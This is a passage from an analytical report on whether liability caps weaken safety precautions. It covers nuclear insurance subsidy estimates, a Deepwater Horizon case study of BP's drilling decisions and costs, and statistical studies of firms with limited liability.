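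Heyes then offered his own range for the subsidy, 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The top of that range is not credible. A large reactor generates about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so 30 cents would be $2.4 billion per reactor, or nearly $250 billion a year for the 103 reactors of the time. Uncovered damage would average that much only if the country had a trillion-dollar accident about every four years.

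The same article says that the work of Heyes and Liston-Heyes suggests a subsidy of 2 to 3 cents. That is also wrong for the United States, where their estimate of $2.3 million a year comes to about 0.03 cents, a hundred times less. The error may come from a misplaced decimal point, or from using the most pessimistic of their calculations for Canada.

### The Canadian scenarios

Heyes and Liston-Heyes applied the method to Ontario's Darlington plant, where the cap was C$75 million and the premium in 1995 was C$125,000 per reactor. They took off 30 percent for the insurer's costs. Experts disagreed about the worst accident, with estimates of its yearly chance running from about 1 in a million to more than 1 in 100,000, so they calculated the subsidy for ten combinations of chance and size. The results are in Canadian dollars per reactor per year, with Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour in brackets:

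| Damage in the worst accident | Chance of 1 in a million | Chance of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| C$1 billion | $0.67 million (0.01) | $1.37 million (0.02) |
| C$10 billion | $14.74 million (0.25) | $16.33 million (0.29) |
| C$20 billion | $31.44 million (0.54) | $33.36 million (0.58) |
| C$40 billion | $64.91 million (1.12) | $69.58 million (1.20) |
| C$100 billion | $164.20 million (2.83) | $208.35 million (3.58) |

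The subsidy rises with the size of the worst accident, as expected, but oddly it barely changes in most rows when that accident is ten times as likely. A 1 in a million annual chance of C$10 billion in damage gives an expected loss of C$10,000 a year, far below the C$14.74 million in the table. Smaller accidents could explain some of the difference, but the premium is too low for them to explain much of it.

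The American result has the same problem. If accidents costing more than $10 billion have a chance of 8 in 10 million, each would have to cost $2 trillion to $3 trillion for the subsidy to reach $2.3 million a year. Accidents costing between $7 billion and $10 billion add little to the subsidy if the probability curve is smooth. Solving the two American conditions exactly, as printed, gives a subsidy of only about $50,000 a year after 1988.

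The way Heyes and Liston-Heyes fitted the curve may explain this. They compared the curve with each of the two facts as a ratio, and looked for values of A and b that made the product of the two ratios close to one. They thought this would bring both ratios close to one, but the product is also one if the curve is a hundred times too high on one fact and a hundred times too low on the other. Dubin and Rothwell devised this test, so their figures may have the same fault. The 1998 correction was right about the insurance contracts, but the $2.3 million figure deserves little trust even if the premiums were accurate.

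### The Congressional Budget Office's estimate

The subsidy can also be estimated from engineers' accident models instead of insurance premiums. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, a chapter of its 2008 study of nuclear power, took the chance of fatal accidents from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and the injuries and property damage from an Energy Department model of a release near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. It estimated a subsidy of about $600,000 per reactor per year, under a cap that was then about $10 billion.

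One of the published figures must be wrong. The chapter says that an accident doing about $500 billion of damage would happen 3 times in 100 million years, which averages $15,000 a year. An average of $600,000 would require about 120 such accidents in 100 million years. That is close to the once-in-a-million-years limit that the NRC study gave for fires killing more than 1,000 people, so the stated frequency may be the wrong figure. The Budget Office warned against treating its result as precise, and tested the effect of a cost ten times higher. The extra $6 million a year would raise the cost of electricity from a new plant by 1 percent.

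The table converts the American estimates to amounts per kilowatt-hour by assuming that each reactor produces 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Reactors produced less in earlier decades, so the older estimates would have been somewhat higher per kilowatt-hour. The General Accounting Office's figures come from the Safe Energy Communication Council's fact sheet and are in 2001 dollars.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year | Cents per kilowatt-hour |
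|---|---|---|
| General Accounting Office, 1975 | $317,000 to $403,000 | 0.004 to 0.005 |
| Dubin and Rothwell, before 1982 | $60 million | 0.75 |
| Dubin and Rothwell, after 1988 | $22 million | 0.28 |
| Energy Information Administration, 1992 | About $28 million | 0.35 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, before 1988 | $13.3 million | 0.17 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, after 1988 | $2.3 million | 0.03 |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | $600,000 | 0.008 |
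| Congressional Budget Office, risk ten times higher | $6 million | 0.08 |

### The chance and size of the worst accidents

*The US government insurance scheme for nuclear power plant accidents no longer makes sense* (Gilinsky, 2020) cites a Japanese research center's estimate that Fukushima will cost about $750 billion in the long run. This exceeds the Budget Office's figure of $500 billion for an accident and is several times the figure in the NRC's report to Congress, but it presumably includes costs that no court would award to victims.

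A simple calculation shows how much these disagreements matter under today's cap. It multiplies the yearly chance of one very large accident by the damage above $16.3 billion, and ignores insurers' costs:

| Yearly chance at one reactor | $100 billion of damage | $500 billion | $750 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $84,000 (0.001 cents) | $484,000 (0.006 cents) | $734,000 (0.009 cents) |
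| 1 in 100,000 | $837,000 (0.01 cents) | $4.8 million (0.06 cents) | $7.3 million (0.09 cents) |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.4 million (0.1 cents) | $48 million (0.6 cents) | $73 million (0.9 cents) |

The largest figure is almost 900 times the smallest, and the operating record is too short to rule out either. American reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years without an accident above the cap, but the probability of that would still be about 60 percent if the chance of such an accident were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A subsidy well below 0.1 cents seems most likely for American plants, though that judgment depends on engineers' models of accidents that have not happened.

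### Entry and care

On these figures, the cap makes little difference to the average cost of nuclear electricity. In 2008 the Budget Office expected that, without a carbon dioxide charge or new federal incentives, power from a new reactor would cost about 30 percent more than power from a new coal or gas plant. Removing the cap would have added at most 1 percent. The subsidy also looks small beside the harm from other fuels. A 1992 study put the environmental cost of Ontario's coal plants, even with scrubbers, at 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour.

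Yet Charles Bair, a vice president of the utility New Brunswick Power, said in 1994 that Canada's cap had been a prerequisite for building its Point Lepreau reactor. He could have been right even if the subsidy was tiny. The estimates assume that an owner could buy the extra insurance at a price close to the average loss, and Heyes and Liston-Heyes say they set aside whether anyone would sell it. Without that insurance, the risk of ruin that worried companies in the 1950s could stop a utility from building, however small the chance. Heyes took the industry's long campaign for renewal as a sign that the subsidy is large, but fear of ruin would explain the campaign even if the subsidy were small.

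The size of the subsidy is a poor guide to the cap's effect on precaution. Suppose the subsidy is $600,000 a year, and a new safety system would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth. The system would prevent an average of $60,000 a year in damage above the cap, so the cap reduces the owner's incentive to buy it by that amount. If the system costs $50,000 a year, this could change the decision. If it costs $5 million a year, the owner would need other reasons to buy it, with or without a cap. The subsidy is the same in both cases because it doesn't reflect which precautions are available or what they cost.

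The size of the subsidy also doesn't reflect how weak owners' incentives are below the cap. The 1988 amendments cut the subsidy by more than 80 percent on Heyes and Liston-Heyes's figures, because reactor owners took over more of the risk from the public. But owners share the bill for an accident equally, so the change probably did little for precaution, as Dubin and Rothwell's simulation suggested. If Congress raised the cap to $1 trillion and kept equal shares, the subsidy would almost disappear, yet each owner would have hardly more reason to be careful. A cash grant, which Heyes preferred, could be a far larger subsidy and still leave the industry's reasons for operating safely intact.

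## Deepwater Horizon as a case study

Examining particular safety decisions and the reasons for them helps show whether a liability cap made a company less careful. The Deepwater Horizon spill left an unusually full record because several official investigations and a federal trial examined the companies' conduct. BP, the oil company that operated the well, could have limited its liability for damages to $75 million unless one of the law's exceptions applied.

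### The decisions on the well

The well, called Macondo, lay under almost a mile of water off Louisiana. BP held the lease and designed the well, Transocean supplied the rig and its crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement. By April 2010 they had found oil and were preparing to seal the well until BP was ready to produce from it. Heavy drilling fluid, called mud, was holding the oil and gas down. Before removing the mud, the crew had to close the bottom of the well with cement. If the cement failed, oil and gas could shoot up the pipe in a blowout.

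BP had planned to use at least 16 centralizers, which hold the steel casing in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. The supplier had only six of the type BP preferred, according to *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. A Halliburton engineer's computer model predicted that six would leave gaps in the cement, so a BP manager had 15 more flown in. John Guide, who led BP's well team, objected that these had loose parts that might come off in the well, and that fitting them would take ten hours. BP used six. The rig and its contractors cost BP roughly $1 million a day, so a ten-hour delay would have cost about $400,000.

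BP also skipped a cement bond log, a test of whether the cement has sealed properly. At a hearing in June 2010, a member of Congress said the test would have cost about $128,000 and taken 9 to 12 hours, and BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, accepted those figures, according to a CNN transcript. Two House committee chairmen criticized this decision and four others. One of the others was BP's choice of a single long casing over a shorter "liner", which would have cost $7 million to $10 million more, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *House panel plans to ask BP's Hayward about five key decisions*. BP had an engineering argument for the long casing. A liner was easier to cement at Macondo, but in theory it was more likely to leak over the life of the well.

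The crew then ran a negative-pressure test, lowering the pressure in the well and watching for inflow. The readings repeatedly showed a flow. BP's supervisors and Transocean's crew found other explanations and declared the test a success. They began replacing the mud with seawater before setting a second plug, and the National Commission could find no good reason for doing the work in that order. The crew missed further warnings over the next two hours.

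The last safeguard was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should have closed automatically after the explosion but failed to. In its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blamed poor maintenance and concluded that the valves would otherwise have sealed the well. The court and the Commission both thought Halliburton's cement was unstable, but the court, unlike the Commission, found that this had not caused the blowout.

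Mother Jones' *BP Disaster was “Avoidable”* (2011) reports that the Commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk, seven of which saved time. The Commission did not decide whether anyone had cut corners on purpose. In November 2010 it had reported no evidence that workers did so to save money. After criticism, it said this did not mean the companies had never sacrificed safety for money, according to International Business Times' *BP, firms made risky decisions before spill*.

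### What BP paid

Within weeks of the explosion, BP promised to pay all legitimate claims. In June 2010, after talks with President Obama, it agreed to pay $20 billion in installments into a fund for victims. It formally waived the liability cap that October, while denying that it had been grossly negligent.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser attribute BP's waiver of the liability cap mainly to political pressure and to the company's need to keep selling fuel to Americans. BP was also unlikely to keep the cap, given the law's exceptions. Congress might also have raised it retroactively, since the Senate bill for a $10 billion cap would have taken effect from April 15, five days before the explosion.

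If BP had successfully invoked the cap, victims could have turned to the federal trust fund, but the law let the fund spend at most $1 billion on any one spill. Ramseur (2011), in *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*, reports that by November 2010 the government had already spent or committed more than $690 million of that on its own response. BP repaid most of this money, but the repayments did not increase what the fund could still spend on the spill, so only about $310 million would have remained for everyone else. Gabison (2012), in *Limited Solution To A Dangerous Problem*, concludes that the law leaves victims of large spills dependent on the polluter's goodwill.

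In September 2014 Judge Carl Barbier ruled that BP's gross negligence and willful misconduct had caused the spill. He assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton (AFP, 2014). BP had already waived the liability cap, but the finding of gross negligence would probably have removed it anyway.

The finding also raised the maximum civil penalty under the Clean Water Act from $1,100 to $4,300 per barrel spilled. JD Supra put BP's exposure at up to $18 billion. In a second ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015) set the size of the spill at 3.19 million barrels to calculate the penalty, which reduced the maximum to $13.7 billion. Later that year, BP settled with the federal government and five Gulf states for up to $20.8 billion, including a civil penalty of $5.5 billion.

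| Cost to BP | Amount | Covered by the $75 million cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | About $14 billion | No |
| Criminal penalties, agreed in 2012 | $4 billion | No |
| Clean Water Act civil penalty | $5.5 billion | No |
| Harm to wildlife and other natural resources | Up to $8.8 billion | Yes |
| Economic losses of state and local governments | Up to $5.9 billion | Yes |
| Losses of individuals and businesses | $15.8 billion paid or agreed by 2012, and more later | Yes |

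In early 2011 BP expected the spill to cost it about $41 billion. By 2018 the total had reached about $65 billion. Taxpayers bore part of this, because BP could deduct many of the payments from its taxable income. In July 2016 BP put its costs at $61.6 billion before tax and $44 billion after tax.

BP's share price fell by more than half in the two months after the explosion, cutting the company's market value by about $100 billion. About half of the fall had reversed by the end of the year. The loss in market value should not be added to the costs in the table, since it largely reflected investors' guesses about those costs. BP did lose the use of a reservoir holding at least 50 million barrels. At $75 a barrel, that oil would have sold for about $3.75 billion, which BP would have shared with its partners.

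### What the other companies paid

BP owned 65 percent of the well, Anadarko 25 percent and MOEX 10 percent. Anadarko's quarter of BP's $41 billion estimate would have been over $10 billion. Anadarko refused to pay its full share, arguing that BP had been grossly negligent, and settled with BP for $4 billion in 2011. MOEX settled for about $1.1 billion.

Transocean paid $1.4 billion in civil and criminal penalties and later about $200 million to private claimants. Together that is about 2.5 percent of the $65 billion the spill cost BP, although the court held Transocean responsible for 30 percent of the fault. Its share was small mainly because BP had agreed in their contract to cover third parties' pollution claims against Transocean for oil that escaped underwater, and in 2012 the court enforced that promise for compensatory damages. Transocean's insurers also paid it $560 million for the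 lost rig. Halliburton settled most of the private claims against it for about $1.1 billion.

Transocean's contract with BP may have done more than the cap to weaken precaution on the rig. Transocean's crew was responsible for watching the well and had a large part in maintaining the blowout preventer, but the contract made BP pay for most of the pollution if the crew failed. Abolishing the cap would not have changed that. BP had a strong reason to supervise Transocean and kept two supervisors on the rig, but they misread the negative-pressure test, as did Transocean's crew.

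Transocean also tried to use a much older liability cap. The Limitation of Liability Act of 1851, which Congress passed to help American shipping compete with foreign fleets, limits a shipowner's liability to the value of the ship after the accident plus its pending earnings. An owner loses this protection if it knew of, or took part in, the fault that caused the accident. The law treats a floating rig as a ship, and the Deepwater Horizon had little value left after it sank. Transocean therefore asked in May 2010 to limit its liability to about $27 million, mostly payments due for its drilling work.

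Judge Carl Barbier refused in 2014 to let Transocean, the rig's owner, limit its liability under the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851. The Act does not limit claims under the Oil Pollution Act, so it mattered mainly for other claims, including those over the 11 deaths. The cap is especially badly designed because it is based on the ship's value after the accident. An owner that counts on the cap therefore expects to owe the least after the worst accidents, when the ship is a total loss.

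### The argument that the cap contributed

Six weeks after the explosion, *A Built-In Incentive for Oil Spills* (Greenstone, 2010) called the cap a classic example of moral hazard. A cap on damages gives an oil company less reason to avoid places where a spill would ruin fisheries or beaches, or to use slower and safer methods. Greenstone thought BP might have inspected the blowout preventer more carefully without the cap, and was unsure whether the company would still have drilled at Macondo.

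In *Drill Baby . . . Spill Baby*, Jones (2010) argued more confidently that the cap had contributed to the disaster. Jones, a lawyer for an association of public water agencies, found it inconceivable that BP's executives had ignored the cap when they weighed risks against rewards. The cap was only about 0.03 percent of BP's 2009 revenue of $239 billion, though Jones mistakenly gave a percentage less than a tenth as large.

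Neither author cites a BP document that mentions the cap. Jones relies on documents gathered by a House committee, which suggest that BP traded safety for time and money, and infers that BP would not have done so unless it felt protected. But companies also save time and money when no cap applies. Jones also concedes that BP's decision-makers may never have imagined a spill this bad, in which case they had little reason to think about who would pay for it.

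In the emails about centralizers, one BP engineer wrote that the team would "probably be fine" with six and that Guide was right about "the risk/reward equation". The risk under discussion was that loose parts might come off in the well, and the main drawback was ten hours of work. Nobody mentioned liability in the parts of the exchange that the Commission quotes.

This silence is weak evidence that the cap did not matter. Cohen, Gottlieb and colleagues (2011) point out in *Deepwater Drilling* that senior managers shape safety by setting policies, such as those on training and pay, to which junior staff respond. A cap could make executives less willing to spend money on safety years before an accident, even if engineers on the rig had never heard of it.

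### Whether the cap could have changed BP's decisions

Even with the cap, BP stood to lose so much from a blowout that the cap should have made little difference to its decisions about inexpensive precautions. The cement bond log would have cost about $600,000, including rig time. The cap did not limit BP's liability for cleanup, which came to $14 billion. Based on that liability alone, the test was worth running if it would have cut the chance of such a blowout by at least 1 in 23,000. If BP had expected to pay the full $65 billion, the threshold would have been about 1 in 108,000. The cap could have changed the decision only if BP thought the reduction was between these two figures.

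BP could not have known in advance that cleanup would cost so much. But Exxon had spent $2.1 billion on cleanup after its tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Even at that price, the test needed to reduce the chance of a blowout by only about 1 in 3,500. On a well that had already given BP so much trouble, this was probably a low bar. (Whether the test would have revealed the fault is another matter. Hayward told Congress that investigators still had to find out.)

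The cap could more easily have affected the choice of casing. If a liner cost an extra $10 million, it was worth buying under the cap only if it reduced the chance of an accident by at least 1 in 1,400. Without the cap, a reduction of 1 in 6,500 was enough. A manager who expected a reduction of 1 in 3,000 would therefore have bought the liner only without the cap. The cap could also have changed other expensive decisions, including whether to drill in a dangerous place. Greenstone's argument about location is therefore more plausible for BP than the claim that the cap explains the last-minute shortcuts.

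BP also had reasons to doubt that the cap would limit what it paid. Exxon paid a total of at least $3.4 billion for the 1989 spill, more than 40 times the later cap. Cohen and colleagues argue that the government can use the threat of criminal charges, as it did with Exxon, to obtain a settlement above the cap. In 2010 four Gulf states also allowed uncapped claims. Texas and Florida imposed strict liability, while Alabama and Mississippi required victims to prove negligence. But Macondo lay off Louisiana, which had copied the federal cap.

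A breach of a safety rule removes the federal cap only if it was a proximate cause of the spill, so Cohen and colleagues go too far in suggesting that any breach, however trivial, would do so. But investigators are likely to find such a breach after a major blowout. A well-advised oil company should therefore have expected that it might keep the $75 million limit after a moderate spill, but probably not after a disaster.

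### Regulation and management

Weak regulation explains at least as much about Macondo as the cap does. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency then in charge of offshore drilling, did not require a negative-pressure test, and neither the agency nor the industry had a standard procedure for running one. MMS inspectors had visited the rig three times in the previous year without reporting a safety problem. Federal penalties for breaking offshore rules totaled only $919,000 in 2009. Viscusi and Zeckhauser doubt that regulators can ever keep up with the industry, because people with the necessary skills earn much more on the rigs than the government pays.

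But weak regulation does not rule out an effect from the cap. If inspectors fail to insist on a precaution, the company's liability becomes a more important reason to take it, so a cap could do more harm in a poorly regulated industry than in a well regulated one.

Some of the failures at Macondo would have cost almost nothing to avoid, which weakens any explanation based on a company's calculations. In December 2009 Transocean nearly lost control of another well, in the North Sea, after its crew passed a similar pressure test and began replacing mud with seawater. Transocean lost more than £5 million and 11 days of work. It prepared a presentation on the lessons but, by its own account, never got it to the crew of Deepwater Horizon. Sending it would have been free, and Transocean had a valuable rig and its employees' lives to protect.

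The National Commission thought bad management was the root cause. BP formally reviewed a well's initial design, but its team could change the procedure in the final days without such a review, and did so repeatedly. Network Rail quotes the Commission's judgment that high profits and the absence of major crises had given the industry "a false sense of security". The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) likewise found that evidence of a failed valve was available before the blowout but nobody acted on it.

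BP also had a poor safety record where the offshore cap did not apply. An explosion at its Texas refinery in 2005 killed 15 workers, and a corroded BP pipeline caused a major spill in Alaska. This suggests the company had a general safety problem, though other laws limited its liability in some of those cases too.

One accident cannot show how much the cap mattered, because nobody can observe how BP would have drilled Macondo without it. Investigators also studied this well because it failed, and did not look as closely at wells where crews took the same shortcuts and nothing happened, or at companies that took more care under the same cap. The accident does show that the prospect of losing billions of dollars was not enough to make BP careful. Removing the cap would have increased its potential losses, but a company already ignoring so much of its own risk might not have responded.

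### Small drillers

A small oil company is more likely than BP to rely on the cap. It sells its oil to refiners and has no filling stations for drivers to boycott. It may have few other federal leases to protect, and it cannot easily afford to waive the cap to protect its reputation.

Suppose a company worth $500 million causes a moderate spill with $100 million of cleanup costs and $300 million of damages. If it keeps the cap, it pays $175 million and survives comfortably. Without the cap, it pays $400 million and loses most of its value. BP would also save $225 million by keeping the cap, but it might well decide that the money was not worth fighting over.

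In a spill as large as Deepwater Horizon, cleanup costs alone would bankrupt a small company, with or without the cap. The cap therefore matters to small companies mainly in moderate spills.

Federal law did little to keep such companies out. In 2011 the owner of an offshore well had to show that it could pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the largest spill the well might cause. The $150 million requirement applied to any possible spill above 105,000 barrels, and Macondo released roughly 40 times that amount. A company had to prove this ability to pay only once, however many wells it had. Cohen and colleagues therefore want Congress to raise the requirement along with any increase in the cap.

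### Two proposals to replace the cap

Viscusi and Zeckhauser's two-tier plan would require a company to show it can pay a set amount in damages ($20 billion for deepwater wells). The company would be strictly liable up to that amount and pay a yearly tax on the risk of damages above it. For other dangerous activities, they suggest setting the amount at the largest damages so far, or at a level with only a 1 in 100 chance of being exceeded in the next decade.

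One proposal would make the company that holds the lease responsible for the whole spill and let it recover money from contractors only as its contracts allowed. This would avoid years of argument over fault and give the company that knows most about the well a reason to choose its contractors carefully. But BP was already in roughly this position with Transocean, the rig's owner. The proposal would have raised the amount at stake for BP but not for Transocean, unless BP had negotiated a different contract.

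The plan would also narrow liability in some ways. It would abolish punitive damages, which exceed the harm done in order to punish. Companies would pay only for direct losses, so a hotel could recover lost profits but its suppliers could not. Regulators would still set broad standards, but they would mainly check that companies could pay for a disaster.

Cohen and colleagues would keep a cap but set it separately for each well, at the estimated cost of the worst possible spill there, and require insurance up to that amount. A shallow well with little pressure might have a low cap, and a well like Macondo one of tens of billions of dollars. If the estimate is right, such a cap does not make the company less careful. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect the well. (A low cap gives them little reason, since they would never have much to pay.)

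Oil companies already had to estimate the largest possible spill when applying for a permit, so regulators could start from those estimates. Estimating the damage in dollars is harder. Deepwater Horizon's damage depended on currents, on microbes that ate much of the oil, and on tourists who stayed away even from clean beaches. A regulator that underestimated the worst case would recreate the problem of a low cap. Viscusi and Zeckhauser's plan requires similar estimates for its tax, but an error in them does less harm because the company remains liable for everything it can pay.

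The two plans differ most over small companies. Cohen and colleagues' plan would let a small company drill if an insurer would accept the risk. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would also count insurance toward the $20 billion, but they expect their requirement to exclude many small companies. If insurers will not sell enough cover, the two plans have much the same effect.

### What Congress and regulators changed

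In July 2010 the House voted to remove the limit on damages from offshore wells. The Senate never voted on a comparable bill, and Congress has not changed the basic structure of the law. The cap has since risen only because regulators adjusted it for inflation. In 2012 Congress directed 80 percent of the Clean Water Act penalties from the spill to the Gulf region, which helped the region recover but did not change what a company would owe for a future spill.

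Regulation changed more than the liability cap did. The Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had both collected drilling revenue and regulated safety, and gave these jobs to separate agencies. New rules in 2010 required negative-pressure tests on wells like Macondo and required companies to adopt formal safety management systems. A 2016 rule added requirements for blowout preventers and well monitoring, some of which the government relaxed in 2019 and partly restored in 2023. Because the cap stayed low while these rules were introduced, any improvement in offshore safety since 2010 is more likely due to regulation, or to the industry's memory of BP's $65 billion bill, than to a change in the cap.

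## Statistical and laboratory studies of firms facing limited liability

Economists can compare many companies before and after a change in how much the law could make them pay, using companies that the change did not affect as a control group. If the two groups followed similar trends until the law changed and then diverged, the change is the most likely cause.

No study appears to have measured how the nuclear cap or the cap on damages from offshore wells affects precaution. The best studies are of companies that bankruptcy or corporate law protects from paying in full. In the economic models, that protection works much like a cap.

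### Small oil companies in Texas

In the 1990s Texas had thousands of very small oil and gas companies. Four-fifths of the state's producers took in less than about $1.05 million a year, in 2010 dollars. A company of that size could contaminate a water supply, or abandon an old well without plugging it, and leave the state to pay.

In June 2001 the legislature required every producer to post a bond or similar financial security. An earlier rule had covered only some producers. The issuer of a bond promises to pay the state if the company fails to clean up, so it charges risky companies more or turns them away. The amounts were modest, at $25,000 to $250,000 for a company that bonded all its wells together, depending on how many it had.

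*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses the staggered introduction of Texas's bond requirement. From March 2002, each company had to comply at its next annual license renewal, and the state assigned the renewal months. For up to a year, some companies therefore needed a bond while similar ones did not yet.

Many small companies left the industry. The table, from Boomhower's online appendix, gives the percentage of companies that left each year, counting years from March.

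| Size of company | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. Companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterwards. When Boomhower weighted companies by the number of leases they ran, abandoned wells fell by 65 percent and violations of two water-protection rules fell by 25 percent.

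According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones. This fits the models, because a large company could already pay for the damage it was likely to do, so requiring a bond added nothing to what it stood to lose.

Of the outcomes measured, blowouts are the closest to a catastrophe, though most are far smaller than the one at Macondo. Blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69 percent in Texas. With neighboring Louisiana as a control group, the estimated fall was 51 percent, but the confidence interval runs from about 5 percent to almost 100 percent.

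Boomhower had only statewide counts of blowouts, because the records were hard to match to individual companies, so the improvement may not have come from the small companies that the rule burdened. The comparison also begins in June 2001, nine months before any company had to comply. Some companies may have prepared early, but a decline that began for another reason would look the same. Boomhower checked the state's other rule changes from those two years and found they were mostly procedural.

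The environmental improvement came partly from bad companies closing and partly from companies taking more care. The public benefits either way, but the study is stronger evidence that judgment-proof companies cause disproportionate harm than it is of how liability affects an individual company's precautions.

### Parent companies and toxic waste

A 1998 Supreme Court ruling had roughly the opposite effect on some large companies, because it reduced what they might have to pay. The federal Superfund law makes companies pay to clean up toxic sites, even long after a plant has closed. Cleaning up one of the worst sites costs $43 million on average, which may be more than the subsidiary that ran the plant is worth.

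Whether the government could then collect from the parent company used to depend on where the plant was. Some federal appeals courts held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Others held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the tests based on control. A parent can now lose no more than its investment in the subsidiary unless it abused the corporate form or ran the polluting plant itself.

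This resembles a cap on a rich company more closely than the Texas rule does, because the parent could often afford the cleanup but the law limited its loss to roughly the value of the subsidiary.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the ruling changed the law with those in regions where courts had already used the narrow test. Their data covered plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants using the same chemicals, so a parent's general decline or a chemical's falling popularity should not distort the result. In the five years after the ruling, the newly protected plants increased their releases of toxic waste into the ground by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others.

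Akey and Appel found no increase in output or employment at these plants, which had instead cut back on precaution. Changes to equipment and production processes that reduce waste became 15 to 17 percent less common. Changes to operating practices, such as better record-keeping, tend to cost less and were as common as before. The economic models predict this pattern, since a company that stands to lose less should drop its most expensive precautions first.

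Most of the effect came from financially weak subsidiaries. That supports Akey and Appel's explanation, because the ruling helps a parent only when its subsidiary cannot pay. Investors also seem to have valued the protection. Around the time of the oral argument, shares in the parents with the most to gain rose about 1 percent relative to the market.

Releases rose when liability fell, even though another federal law regulated how working plants handled toxic waste throughout this period. This weakens Chief Justice Burger's argument that a liability cap matters little when a regulator reviews safety. But regulators examine reactors much more closely than most factories, so a reactor owner has less room to cut back on precautions.

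The plants' self-reporting of releases is probably not a serious weakness, because the government penalizes false reports but not high ones, and an audit found that the plants' estimates were within 3 percent of the auditors' for most industries. The study's focus on routine waste is a more important limitation. A plant manager decides every year how much waste to bury and sees the savings at once. Skipping protection against an unlikely disaster also saves money at once, but the manager usually gets no sign that the danger has grown.

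### Tanker spills after 1990

The Oil Pollution Act raised the federal liability cap for ships, from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton (a measure of the ship's size) for a large tanker, and states could still impose more. Tankers then spilled much less oil in American waters. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the law's caps, although it concerns ships rather than wells.

The same law complicated research by also requiring tankers to have double hulls, which owners had to adopt in stages until 2015. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) lists several other changes from about the same time. Ports did more to check the safety of visiting ships, the private societies that certify ships enforced their standards more strictly, and the companies that hired tankers improved their own inspections.

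Later statistical work found that higher liability and double hulls each reduced the number of spills. The result for double hulls is easier to believe because owners adopted them gradually, so researchers can track the change from year to year. Liability rose for every tanker at once, so its estimated effect probably includes the effects of other improvements that began around 1990 and the shock of the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill.

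*U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem*, published in Oil & Gas Journal the year after the Act passed, reports that tanker owners around the world were looking for ways to shield themselves from the new liability. Industry officials warned that some of these methods could make spills more likely. Shipowners often put each vessel in a separate company that owns nothing else, and such a company has little reason to care whether the cap is high or low.

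### Damage caps and hospital safety

Medical malpractice law provides the closest test of a liability cap in the strict sense. Many American states limit what a court can award an injured patient for pain and suffering, but not for lost wages or medical bills. Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas adopted such caps between 2003 and 2005.

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared hospitals in those five states with hospitals in states that did not change their law. It used official safety indicators, which count harms that good care should usually prevent. These harms became more common after the caps. According to Relias Media, which publishes news for hospital managers, Black found that injuries rose but deaths did not.

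Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found a smaller effect. They studied damage caps and similar reforms using hospital records from 1979 to 2005, and concluded that liability has at most a modest effect on the quality of care. Doctors seemed to respond more when a state changed the standard courts used to judge negligence. The two studies cover different years and measure different things, so both could be right.

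Hospital caps differ from the nuclear and oil caps in how they affect the people being sued. Insurers pay most malpractice awards, so a cap saves the doctor little money directly. But patients' lawyers usually take a share of the award as their fee. If a cap makes the award too small, no lawyer will take the case, and the doctor avoids a lawsuit. A cap on damages from a nuclear disaster would not have this effect, because thousands of people would sue in any case. The hospital evidence gives good reason to think that caps can weaken precaution, but it doesn't reliably show how much the nuclear cap does so.

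### Accidents that victims can help prevent

Liability can also make potential victims less careful, because they expect someone else to pay for their injuries. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft over accidents in planes more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) compared planes on either side of this age limit and found that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent when the maker's liability ended. Owners and pilots flew somewhat less, especially at night, and were more likely to take precautions such as filing a flight plan.

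Tabarrok explains in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that the improvement must have come from owners and pilots, because the makers had sold these planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them. For the same reason, the study does not test whether a manufacturer designs a new plane less carefully when it knows its liability will end after 18 years. A reactor's designer and operator make many of their most important safety decisions under the liability rules that will apply after an accident, so this untested question matters more for them.

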